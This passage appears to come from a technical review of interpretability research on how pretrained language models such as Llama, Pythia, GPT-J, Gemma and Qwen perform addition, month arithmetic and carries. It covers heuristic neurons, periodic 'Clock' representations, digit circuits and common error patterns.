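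For direct heuristics, the procedure first multiplies the neuron's activation on each prompt by the logit that its output direction gives to the correct answer. To match a direct heuristic, a neuron therefore has to fire on the sums the heuristic covers and raise the logits of their answers. A neuron can match several heuristics.

In Llama 3 8B, 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator matched at least one heuristic. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the rest, although those neurons also affected the answers. No independent record exists of what each neuron does, so Nikankin and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 by estimating false and missed matches by hand.

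The same threshold is much stricter for some heuristics than for others. About half of all prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron unrelated to parity would score about 0.5 on that test. A neuron unrelated to results ending in 64 would score only about 0.01 on the test for that pattern. The 91% therefore probably includes both close and loose matches. A neuron can pass with up to 40% of its strongest prompts outside the pattern.

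### Removing the heuristics

If a heuristic helps with the prompts that fit it, removing its neurons should lower accuracy more on those prompts than on others. Nikankin and colleagues tested this for each heuristic on 100 prompts that fit and 100 that did not, all of which the model normally answers correctly. Setting the heuristic's neurons to zero lowered accuracy on the fitting prompts by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the other prompts.

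Most answers are still correct after a drop of 29 points. Nikankin and colleagues attribute this partly to imperfect heuristics, which do not fire on every prompt that they should. Each prompt also activates several kinds of heuristic, so the remaining ones can still produce the right answer.

In a second experiment, they chose which neurons to remove based on the prompt. For 226 − 68, for example, they listed the heuristics that fit the operands and the correct result, then removed the neurons that best matched those heuristics. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons from heuristics that did not fit. The result held in all four models, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3 70B than in Pythia or GPT-J.

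The experiments are good evidence that the labels identify neurons that matter for particular sums, but weaker evidence that the model has no general algorithm. The second experiment uses the correct answer to choose which neurons to remove, so it removes many that favour that answer. Removing them would damage the output whether they apply separate rules or convert an already computed sum into logits.

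### Why the model still makes mistakes

A model that relies on a bag of heuristics could get a sum wrong because no heuristic covers it, or because the heuristics that cover it do not favour the right answer strongly enough. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers from Llama 3 8B. The prompts with incorrect answers had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so missing heuristics do not explain the errors. But those neurons contributed slightly less in total to the logit of the right answer than the matching neurons did on prompts with correct answers.

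This explanation is tentative because the difference was small and the sample had only 100 prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a similar conclusion about GPT-J. They found that forgotten carries did not explain the model's errors, which likely came from the step that produces the logits. Both studies suggest that the models often have the relevant information but do not raise the right answer's logit far enough above the others.

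Nikankin and colleagues infer that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture. Their results also show that a model can rely on heuristics and still be accurate. They found heuristic neurons in all four models, but on addition with operands up to 300, both Llama models scored 97%, while Pythia scored 30% and GPT-J 23%, even though Llama 3 8B is only slightly larger than Pythia.

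### Heuristics during Pythia's training

The developers of Pythia published copies of the model, called checkpoints, from different points in its training. Nikankin and colleagues examined 13 of them, from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, to the final step, 143,000.

They checked when each heuristic neuron in the final model first matched its heuristic during training. Some already did at step 23,000, and the share rose gradually after that. A neuron counts as a match only once its overlap reaches 0.6, so some that seem to appear late may have had a weaker version of the pattern earlier.

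The earlier checkpoints also contained heuristic neurons that the final model no longer uses in the same way, but these mattered less. The neurons shared with the final model accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' contribution at each checkpoint.

Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that Pythia started with a different algorithm and later replaced it with the heuristics. They repeated the prompt-based ablation at every checkpoint, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time. This would be surprising if another method could produce the answers without those neurons.

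This differs from grokking in the toy networks, where a general solution replaces memorized answers. But the experiment does not cover the first 23,000 training steps, when Pythia learned most of what it needed to become good at arithmetic.

### Do the heuristics and the Clock conflict?

In both accounts, attention heads bring the operands to the equals sign, and MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer, mostly through about 1% of their neurons. The accounts differ on what those neurons compute.

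Some of the disagreement may come from the prompts. Kantamneni and Tegmark used only operands from 0 to 99, and pairs in that range make up about a ninth of the pairs Nikankin and colleagues used. GPT-J seems to represent numbers from 100 upwards differently, so a result for small operands may not carry over to larger ones.

For GPT-J on small numbers, the two accounts probably do not conflict outright. Removing the helix from an operand's vector did about as much damage as removing the whole vector, so any heuristics that GPT-J applies to these sums must get most of their information from the helix. Nikankin and colleagues also describe the Fourier features that earlier work found in a fine-tuned model as one part of a more complex mechanism.

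A heuristic neuron may also be one that responds to only part of a periodic feature's cycle. Suppose a neuron receives a wave with period 10 that peaks at sums ending in 5. The wave's value is 1 at 125 and 0.81 at 124 and 126. If the neuron fires only above 0.9, it responds to exactly the sums that end in 5, and the sorting procedure would label it a digit-pattern heuristic. Similarly, a wave with period 2 would produce a neuron that responds only to odd results or only to even ones.

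Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons in GPT-J whose inputs and outputs both fit this description. They examined the 693 neurons that account for 80% of the direct effect on the logits. These neurons typically raised and lowered the logits of number tokens periodically, and when a neuron's input depended mainly on a wave of one period, its output often had the same main period. But the outputs were too complicated to describe well with simple sines and cosines.

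Ranges are a harder case because waves repeat. Suppose a neuron fires when a wave with period 100 and a peak at 125 exceeds 0.6. It responds to sums from 111 to 139, but also to sums from 11 to 39 and from 211 to 239. A neuron that responds to only one of these ranges needs something more, such as a wave with a longer period or the linear part of the helix.

Two of the addition neurons that Nikankin and colleagues list, both in layer 31 of Llama 3 8B, differ in this way. The ten number tokens that one promotes most all end in 63 or 64 and include 63, 164, 263, 364 and 963, which fits a wave with period 100. The other's top ten are 250 to 259, with none near 150 or 350. A multiplication neuron in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13, a period that the helix does not contain.

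These examples do not rule out a periodic account, because enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a limited range of numbers. The account explains something only if a few waves, shared by many neurons, are enough. In GPT-J, the fits with four periods and a linear part recovered most, but not all, of the selected neurons' accuracy, so other kinds of patterns may also contribute.

The two accounts might also both be right, with heuristics describing single neurons and the Clock describing their combined output. The toy networks in which Yip and colleagues found numerical integration show how this could work. Each neuron there responds to part of a circle, and someone who labelled the neurons one at a time might well call them heuristics. But their responses are evenly spaced around the circle and together approximate an exact trigonometric formula, which a list of the separate patterns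 would miss.

### Testing the connection in Llama

Researchers can distinguish these possibilities by testing whether the patterns of individual neurons combine into something regular. If the neurons follow unrelated rules, there is no reason for those with different patterns to write to a few shared circles. If they are parts of one periodic computation, neurons with the same period should write to the same circle and together give the correct angle.

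The 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues identified in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B pass this test. The researchers trained a search procedure to find the directions that determine the model's answer, then chose the few neurons whose outputs overlapped most with those directions, without selecting for periodicity. Each neuron still fires with the same period as the circle it writes to. The groups for different periods write in perpendicular directions, so they do not interfere with one another.

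Two of the neurons have period 2. One responds when an even and an odd number give an odd sum, and the other when two even numbers give an even sum. They write along the same line in opposite directions, so they form two parts of one periodic feature, although each would look like a simple parity heuristic on the grid of operands. Feucht and colleagues set only these two neurons to zero on questions about months, which use the same neurons, and probability moved from the right answer to neighbours of the wrong parity. The other periods still indicated roughly the right answer, but the model could no longer distinguish it as well from adjacent numbers.

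This is the best evidence so far that some heuristic neurons are slices of periodic features, and it supports the idea of two levels. However, it covers 28 neurons in one layer, whereas the bag of heuristics covers 3,200 in 16 layers of a slightly older Llama model. The method may also have missed neurons with long periods, which are the most relevant to ranges. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge the circles when steering the model, which they take as a sign that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. Range heuristics in later layers could be one reason.

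Changing the circles while recording the heuristic neurons in later layers would be more decisive. Rotating the period-10 circle from 5 to 6 should switch off neurons for results ending in 5 and switch on those for results ending in 6, but leave neurons for results between 120 and 150 unchanged. If changing the longer-period circles also has no effect on these range neurons, their information about the size of the answer must come from somewhere else. A similar test in GPT-J could start by comparing the neurons that the two studies selected there.

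Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku also seems to combine different kinds of information. For 36 + 59, one path uses features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to estimate a sum near 92. A parallel path uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5, and together the two paths give 95. The last-digit path fits a wave with period 10, but some other features respond to numbers with fixed leading digits, a pattern that a few waves do not describe well. The features come from an approximation of the model's MLPs, so they may divide up the computation differently than its neurons do. When asked how it got 95, the model described adding the units and carrying the 1, which matches neither path.

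All the models in the bag-of-heuristics study have tokens for multi-digit numbers. Nikankin and colleagues point out that people do arithmetic by separating numbers into digits, so a model with one token per digit might work differently. Such a model could still use heuristics, but it would need rules about digits and carries for each output digit, rather than rules that select one answer from hundreds of number tokens.

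## Month and weekday arithmetic in Llama

"What month is six months after August?" is a modular addition problem in ordinary language. August is month 8, and 8 + 6 = 14. Subtracting 12 leaves 2, which is February. Weekdays wrap around after 7 and hours after 24. Results from the toy networks suggest a specific way that a pretrained model might answer such questions.

If a network trained only on addition modulo 12 learned the Clock algorithm, each of its circles would return to its starting point after 12 steps, with periods such as 12, 6, 4 or 3. On the circle with period 12, each month is 30 degrees past the previous one. August is at 240 degrees, and adding six months, or 180 degrees, gives 420 degrees. This is the same position as 60 degrees, which is February, so the network needs no separate step to wrap around the year.

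Feucht and colleagues tested this idea in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the model instead adds 8 and 6 to get 14, using the same circles and neurons it uses for ordinary sums. Later layers then turn 14 into February.

### Circles for weekdays and months

The toy prediction was plausible because pretrained models place weekdays and months on circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a vector down into a few components from a large learned set. In both models, the weekdays lay around one circle in calendar order and the months around another. In Mistral, "winter" fell between December and January.

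Engels and colleagues then gave GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Four months from January is", with durations of up to twelve months or seven days. Llama got 143 of 144 month questions right, Mistral 125 and GPT-2 only 10. On weekdays, Llama got 29 of 49 right, Mistral 31 and GPT-2 8. GPT-2 has the circles too, so they are not enough for calendar arithmetic.

In Mistral and Llama, the circles affect the answer. The researchers moved the starting day or month to another position on its circle and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over the prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector. But they made this change at the token for the starting day or month, before the model adds anything. The experiment therefore shows that the model reads the starting day or month from the circle, but doesn't show that it adds by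 rotating.

The evidence about the addition itself was less direct. Engels and colleagues took Mistral's layer 25 activations and subtracted everything that the starting day and the duration could explain separately. What remained formed a clear circle for the resulting day. They suggested that the late MLPs might use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm.

A month circle can also arise without any arithmetic. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" more often with August, so months that are close in the year occur with similar words. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) reports that word embeddings built from such statistics still arrange the months in a circle even without any co-occurrences between months. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) proves a more general result, which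 implies the circle if the co-occurrence statistics have the symmetry of a 12-step cycle.

The model probably doesn't use positions between the weekdays either. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday slightly towards Sunday in Mistral, which suggested a continuous scale of time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reports such shifts in Llama 3.1 8B too, but clock times moved a weekday by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", had effects of similar size. Moving a weekday halfway towards its neighbour changed the model's predicted hour for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while a move of the same size in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

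They conclude that the weekdays behave more like seven separate states than like points on a continuous ring. Separate states are consistent with the Clock, which needs only seven points to add whole days, but also with a model that first looks up a number for each day.

### Accuracy falls when the answer wraps around

Feucht and colleagues used questions about months, weekdays and hours, with offsets of up to two full cycles. A typical hours question is what time it will be four hours after 18:00. The table groups accuracy by the sum before any wraparound. For months, sums up to 12 are in the first cycle, 13 to 24 in the second and 25 to 36 in the third.

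| Task | Questions | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 288 | 100% | 68.1% | 30.8% | 65.3% |
| Weekdays | 98 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% | 71.4% |
| Hours | 1,152 | 100% | 81.1% | 17.8% | 70.8% |

Llama does much worse on month questions that wrap past December, such as four months after November, than on those that don't, such as four months after January. If it rotated around a circle of months, wrapping should not make a question harder, so January seems to act as the start of a sequence. Llama also does poorly on explicit questions such as "What is (8 + 6) mod 12?", even when the sums are in the same range as in the calendar questions, so it does not seem to have a reliable general procedure for remainders that it could apply to months.

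Accuracy alone is weak evidence about the method a model uses, though. With offsets of up to 12 months, Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the month questions right, while the slightly older Llama 3 8B missed only one of the 144 that Engels and colleagues asked. Of those 144 questions, 78 wrap past December. The prompts differed, and Engels and colleagues compared only the scores of the month names, so other tokens could not count as wrong answers.

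### Locating the sum in layer 18

Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search to locate the calculation. This method looks for a few directions that carry one quantity, such as the starting month, and tests them with a form of activation patching. Copying the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should change the answer from June to December.

Patching the starting point or the offset at the last token, just before the layer 18 MLP, gave the predicted answer in 93 to 99% of test cases on the three calendar tasks. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and patching the answer directly now worked in 85% of cases for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP, as it does in ordinary addition.

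If the model adds by rotating around a circle of months, that circle should be present at this point. Probes found a circle for the starting month at that month's token in layers throughout the model, but they did not reliably find one for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25. The probes searched only the five directions of greatest variation, so they might have missed a fainter circle in layer 18. Still, the model may arrange the answer on a circle after it has done the addition, which could also explain the late circle that Engels and colleagues saw in Mistral.

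Patching between calendar questions and ordinary sums gives more direct evidence. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=", copied the part of the layer 18 vector that carries the answer, and inserted it into an unrelated month question. The model should then answer February. On month questions, it gave the predicted answer about as often as it answers ordinary month questions correctly. The success rate was at least 40% on all three tasks.

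They also patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, which should make the model answer 14. The model gave the predicted number in more than 60% of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. Sums of 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but they produced different numbers after patching. So at layer 18 the model has the full sum and has not yet reduced it to a month.

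The 60% success rate includes cases where the model answered 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama does not represent the hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are always small. The circles make this error likely because numbers that are 100 apart have the same position on each circle.

### Base-10 circles for months

Feucht and colleagues looked for the circles by training probes only on ordinary sums. For every period from 1 to 150, one probe predicted the sine of the sum's angle and another predicted the cosine. The signal was clearest at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, and strong but more diffuse at longer periods, from which they chose 50 and 100. When they applied the same probes to calendar questions, the sums again lay on circles with base-10 periods.

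The table compares the two routes for computing six months after August. The first row shows the circle that a toy network might use, and the other rows have periods that Feucht and colleagues used to steer Llama's answers about months.

| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum (14) | The number 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 240° | 180° | 60° | 60° |
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 216° | 72° | 288° | 144° |
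| 10 | 288° | 216° | 144° | 72° |
| 20 | 144° | 108° | 252° | 36° |
| 50 | 57.6° | 43.2° | 100.8° | 14.4° |

When the month numbers add up to 14, the sum has the same position as 2, or February, if the period is 12. With periods of 5, 10, 20 and 50, 14 and 2 have different positions, so a later part of the model has to learn that 14 also means February.

To check that the model uses these circles, the researchers steered it by changing its layer 18 vector. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7, so moving the vector to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. Averaged over all the questions, the probability moved to the intended answer on all three calendar tasks, even though the probes had not been trained on any calendar task.

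Steering was less consistent on single questions. It worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January", and it required the enlarged circles described earlier. Steering shows that later layers can convert a number on these circles into a month, but it does not test the wraparound because the month targets ran only from 1 to 12. The evidence for the wraparound comes from patching in ordinary sums above 12.

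### Shared addition neurons

Layer 18 has 28 addition neurons. Of these, 16 are also important for months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Feucht and colleagues found only one neuron outside the addition set, and it was important for hours. The addition neurons that are not important for months and weekdays have long periods, which make little difference when the sums are small. One neuron with period 10 responds in the same way to seven hours after 06:00 and seven months after June, and also responds to seventeen hours after 16:00.

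The next table shows the effect of setting either these 28 neurons or all other neurons in layer 18 to zero. The offsets are at most one cycle, and the accuracies with no neurons set to zero differ by up to four points from those reported for the main task.

| Task | Unchanged | Other layer 18 neurons at zero | The 28 neurons at zero | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
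| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The same neurons mattered when the researchers reworded the questions. On one new weekday prompt, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% without these neurons. But the model still did much better than random guessing on every calendar task, so other components must contribute. The model may use other addition neurons or a separate method for familiar calendar questions, and the experiment does not show which.

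Calendar questions also give a clue about the multiplication that researchers have struggled to find in pretrained models. In ordinary sums, each gated neuron multiplies two readings, each of which depends on both operands. In the hours task, however, 17 of the 28 neurons take one reading mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the offset. For example, in one neuron with period 5, one reading responds to hours divisible by 5 and the other to offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. The Clock algorithm requires this kind of product, so Llama may combine the inputs in much the same way as the toy model, though with different periods.

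### From 14 to February

Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the later layers turn 14 into February, so the mechanism is still unknown. The model might subtract 12, or it might have learned separately that 14 and 26 both mean February. The circle that appears in layers 22 to 25 could be part of the conversion or only its result.

The errors suggest that converting the total into a month is a weak point. For month questions that Llama got wrong, such as twenty months after October, patching into an ordinary sum revealed the correct total (here, 30) 63% of the time. In those cases Llama had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month. When the sum was large, its wrong answers were also often a regular distance from the right one, which is unlikely under random guessing.

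Researchers also only partly understand how the model gets the number 8 from the word "August" before the addition. Earlier work had found signs that models represent months as numbers. *Successor Heads* (2023), a study of attention heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, found a feature that "February" shares with 2, 32 and 172. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a head that, given a month, outputs the next rank in order rather than the next month.

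Weekdays are more puzzling, perhaps because people disagree about which day comes first. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into ordinary sums, they expected Monday to act as 1, but the results were consistently 4 higher, as if Monday were 5. Steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. The researchers are confident that the model uses the addition neurons for weekdays, but do not claim to understand how it numbers the days.

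### Reuse and the limits of the toy prediction

Later work found signs of reuse outside calendar problems. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million passages and grouped neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions, without choosing a task for each group in advance. One group of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 does addition. In a passage about 43 active cases, 40 of them at the border, the model predicted "three" for the remainder with 88% probability. Without these neurons, its top prediction was "four".

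Shilov and colleagues also checked whether a simpler method, which uses gradients to estimate each neuron's effect, would find the same neurons as Feucht and colleagues. The method's top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 17 of Feucht and colleagues' 28 neurons for addition and 13 of their 16 for months. This supports the choice of neurons, but the two teams share members and studied the same model, so it does not show that other models work the same way. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the most important arithmetic neurons overlap across written sums, word problems and code, while lower-ranked ones are more specific to one format.

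If Llama reuses its ordinary addition neurons for months, that would explain why the toy prediction gets the periods wrong. A network that only adds modulo 12 doesn't need to distinguish 14 from 2. Llama does, because it also has to add prices and ages, but it can use the same neurons for months as long as later layers convert the result to a month. A toy network trained on both ordinary sums and calendar questions might therefore be a better guide to Llama than one trained on modular addition alone.

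This explanation is untested, and the evidence for base-10 addition of months comes from a single model. Feucht and colleagues also asked only about moving forward in time, not which month comes four months before July or how many months separate two dates. A model trained on far more calendar arithmetic might still learn a circle of 12 for months.

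## Digits and carries in pretrained models

The toy models that add long numbers process each answer digit separately and resolve each carry before writing the digit that depends on it. Researchers have found that several pretrained models also process digits separately. The evidence that these models resolve carries in advance is weaker, and many of their errors occur where a carry is hardest to determine.

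### Digits in the representation of a number

Llama 3 8B has a single token for 833, but its errors suggest that it represents the digits separately. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, gave it 5,000 sums of seven numbers with totals below 1,000, and most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, whose answer is 833, Llama is more likely to answer 823 or 633 than 831 or 834. A model that added noisy quantities would show the opposite pattern. In sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last one.

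Levy and Geva then trained probes to read each digit from the vector at a number's last token. Each probe predicted a point on a circle with ten positions, one for each digit from 0 to 9. They trained the probes on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested them on another 200. From layer 3 onwards, the probes got every digit right for an average of 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, which gives each digit its own token. When the probes read digits in other bases, accuracy stayed below 20% for most bases. A probe that used a single circle for the whole number predicted the exact value less than 1% of the time.

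These results do not require a separate circle for each digit. On one smooth circle with period 100, like the one in the helix, numbers ending in 50 to 59 lie between 180 and 212.4 degrees. If a probe rotates this circle back by 16.2 degrees, all ten end up nearest the point for the digit 5, at 180 degrees. Smooth circles with periods of 10, 100 and 1,000 could therefore also yield the last three digits, if they were precise enough.

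To test whether Llama uses this information, Levy and Geva gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle at layer 3. Moving the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the intended number in 10 to 15% of cases and came close in about half. A similar change along a straight line worked less than 1% of the time. Llama thus seems to use the circles, but it may also represent the number in other ways or may already have passed on some of the information by layer 3.

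### Separate circuits for hundreds, tens and units

A model could represent digits separately without adding them column by column. Using three-digit sums without carries, Baeumel and colleagues looked in *Modular Arithmetic* for MLP neurons whose activation depends mainly on the digits in one column. A neuron in the units circuit should respond similarly to 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211, which all have 7 + 1 in the units column.

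They then copied one circuit's activations from one sum into another. For example, copying the units circuit's activations from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should change the answer to 573. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to exactly the intended one.

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
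| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

All three models have multi-digit tokens, so the tokenizer does not force them to treat digits separately. The separation is imperfect. Swapping the units circuit in Llama 3 8B lowered the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points but raised that of the intended answer by only 31. About 30 points went to numbers that do not combine digits from the two answers. The circuits are also large. On average, about 60% of the MLP neurons in a layer of Llama 3 8B belong to one of them, far more than the roughly 1% that other researchers found sufficient for arithmetic.

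Gemma 2 9B writes one digit at a time. When the next digit is the hundreds digit, the hundreds circuit takes up 70 to 90% of the neurons in each layer, the tens circuit is large only in layers 28 to 31, and no neurons qualify for a units circuit. This fits the task, because the model writes the tens and units digits in later steps. Digit circuits therefore appear under both kinds of tokenization, but only the models with multi-digit tokens need all three at once.

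In Llama 3 8B, these circuits do not seem to pass carries to one another. Baeumel and colleagues copied the units circuit's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where adding the units produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than the probability of 582, the answer that includes the carry. Other neurons may handle carries, as other nodes do in the toy models. The search could easily have missed them because it used only sums without carries.

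### The one-digit lookahead rule

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues proposed that pretrained models estimate the carry into the digit they are about to write by looking only at the next column to the right. Suppose the digits in that column sum to t, and the largest carry it could receive is c. The rule compares two values, both rounded down to a whole number:

carry if the column receives nothing = t / 10

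carry if the column receives c = (t + c) / 10

If the two agree, that value is the carry. If they differ, the rule picks one at random. When a model adds two numbers, c is 1.

For the leading digit of 147 + 293, t, the sum of the tens digits, is 13. Both 13/10 and 14/10 round down to 1, which gives the correct digit, 4. For 147 + 255, t is 9. Since 9/10 rounds down to 0 and 10/10 is 1, the rule cannot determine whether the leading digit is 3 or 4.

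Just before Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B wrote the first digit of an answer, linear probes could decode that digit from their activations with high accuracy. The probes decoded the tens digit less reliably, and the units digit less than 24% of the time.

Baeumel and colleagues then tested five types of three-digit sum, with 100 examples of each. The table shows how often the models got the leading digit right.

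| Type of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models have trouble in the two cases where the rule is no better than a guess, but they still do better than chance. The two cases differ only in the units column. A model with no information about that column would predict a carry equally often in both, so its two accuracies would add up to 100%. They add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. All three models must therefore have some information about whether the units carry, even though probes could rarely read the units digit of the answer.

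The models' overall accuracy suggests the same thing. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that the rule should get 97.4% of leading digits right, but they treat all 19 possible column sums as equally likely. With random digits, 9 is the most common sum, so the rule would get about 95% right, and even the best guess from one column would get only about 96%. Gemma 2 9B got 98.8% right without a worked example in the prompt. Mistral got 94.0% and Gemma 2 2B got 92.2%.

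An intervention in Gemma 2 9B shows that the model chooses the first digit at least partly by looking one column ahead. The researchers copied the tens circuit's activations from 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens carry, into 347 + 231 = 578, where they don't. The probability of 5 as the first digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of 6 rose by 48.8. In Llama 3 8B, the same kind of swap had mainly changed the tens digit and left the hundreds digit unchanged. The two models may use their tens circuits differently because Gemma does not yet have to write the tens digit when it predicts the hundreds digit.

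### More numbers and longer numbers

When a model adds more than two numbers, a column can receive a larger carry, so more column sums don't determine the carry into the next column. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits sum to 28, and the units could carry anything from 0 to 3. The carry into the hundreds is therefore 2 or 3, and the rule cannot determine whether the leading digit is 8 or 9. The units sum to 21 and carry 2, which makes the tens 30 and the answer 901.

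| Numbers added | Largest carry | Rule must guess if the column sum ends in | Published prediction | With random digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 3 | 7 to 9 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 5 | 5 to 9 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 7 | 3 to 9 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 to 9 | 55.5% | 55% |

Baeumel and colleagues tested the models on 5,000 sums for each number of operands from 2 to 11. As the number of operands grew, the accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models on the first digit fell roughly as predicted, but with about eight or more operands it was lower than predicted. The researchers suspect that such long sums are rare in training data.

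Llama 3 8B got at least 99% of the leading digits right on all five types of three-digit sum, including those where the tens sum to 9. It writes each of these answers as a single token, so Baeumel and colleagues looked for the same limit between tokens, using six-digit numbers, which Llama writes as two three-digit tokens. In 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016, the carry into the thousands starts in the tens column and passes through a hundreds column that sums to 9.

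Both sizes of Llama 3 did worst on the thousands digit of such sums. The 70B model got it right 48% of the time, compared with 67% when the carry came directly from the hundreds and 79% when there was no carry. The drop from 79% to 67% suggests the model has trouble with carries between tokens even when looking one digit ahead would be enough.

The one-layer toy model also makes errors on carries that pass through several columns, but it tends to miss them, whereas the pretrained models also add carries that should not be there. The causes may differ too. Two layers were enough for other toy models, and pretrained models have dozens, so a shortage of these carries in the pretraining data is a more plausible explanation for their errors than a lack of depth. Nobody has tested this in the models above.

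### A carry as a continuous quantity

Wen and colleagues, who had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers without written working, offer a different account, which allows a model to have partial information about distant columns. They propose that at each digit the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ two columns to the right, and so on. The correct carry is Φ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. For 147 + 255, it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, so a small error in the estimate would lose the carry.

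If the model's estimate contains random noise, errors should be most common when Φ is close to a whole number. Qwen's errors followed this pattern, and the best-fitting noise had a standard deviation of about 0.05. With this much noise, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about a third of the time, but almost never in 147 + 293. The estimated noise rose to 0.12 for sums of four numbers and 0.25 for sums of five.

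This would explain why the models in the lookahead tests did better than guessing. With noise of 0.05 and random digits, when the tens sum to 9, a model should get about 68% of leading digits right if the units carry and about 76% if the units don't. Gemma 2 2B scored 68% and 75%. The match may be a coincidence, since the noise level comes from a different model and task. Mistral and Gemma 2 9B did better when the units carried, which noise alone does not explain.

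Wen and colleagues also found that the carry is the weaker part of Qwen's calculation. They used probes on the last layer to read the column's digit sum and the incoming carry, then combined the two to get the answer digit. This gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Replacing the probe's carry with the true one raised accuracy to 96.0%, while replacing its digit sum with the true one raised accuracy only to 90.5%. They could also change the output by moving the last-layer vector towards a higher or lower carry. But the answer is almost settled by the last layer, so this is weak evidence about how the model calculates the carry.

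Controlling a carry earlier in the calculation is harder. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) could read carries from Olmo-3-7B-Instruct with probes but could not reliably change them. Dalton chose pairs of sums in which swapping one carry should change exactly one answer digit. Distributed alignment search, the method used to locate sums in Llama's month calculations, produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of test pairs, while activation patching produced it in none of 64 pairs.

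In the toy models, patching a carry changed the answer as the algorithm predicts. No comparable experiment has yet isolated a carry that a pretrained model resolves across several columns. Dalton's negative results do not rule out such a carry, because the model may spread it over many components or store it somewhere the interventions did not reach.

### Errors on long sums

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, mostly from 2025, on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits. They gave each model 100 sums of each length and told it to write only the answer. Most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell further with length, though not steadily.

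Two kinds of mistake explained 92.4% of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 87.9% by Claude Opus 4.1, 77.5% by GPT-4o and 62.9% by GPT-5. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways by a few places. In a close carry error, the model carries from a column that totals 9, or fails to carry from one that totals 10. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 mostly misaligned the numbers. Across all the models tested, 8,081 wrong answers fitted only misalignment and 9,347 fitted only a close carry error.

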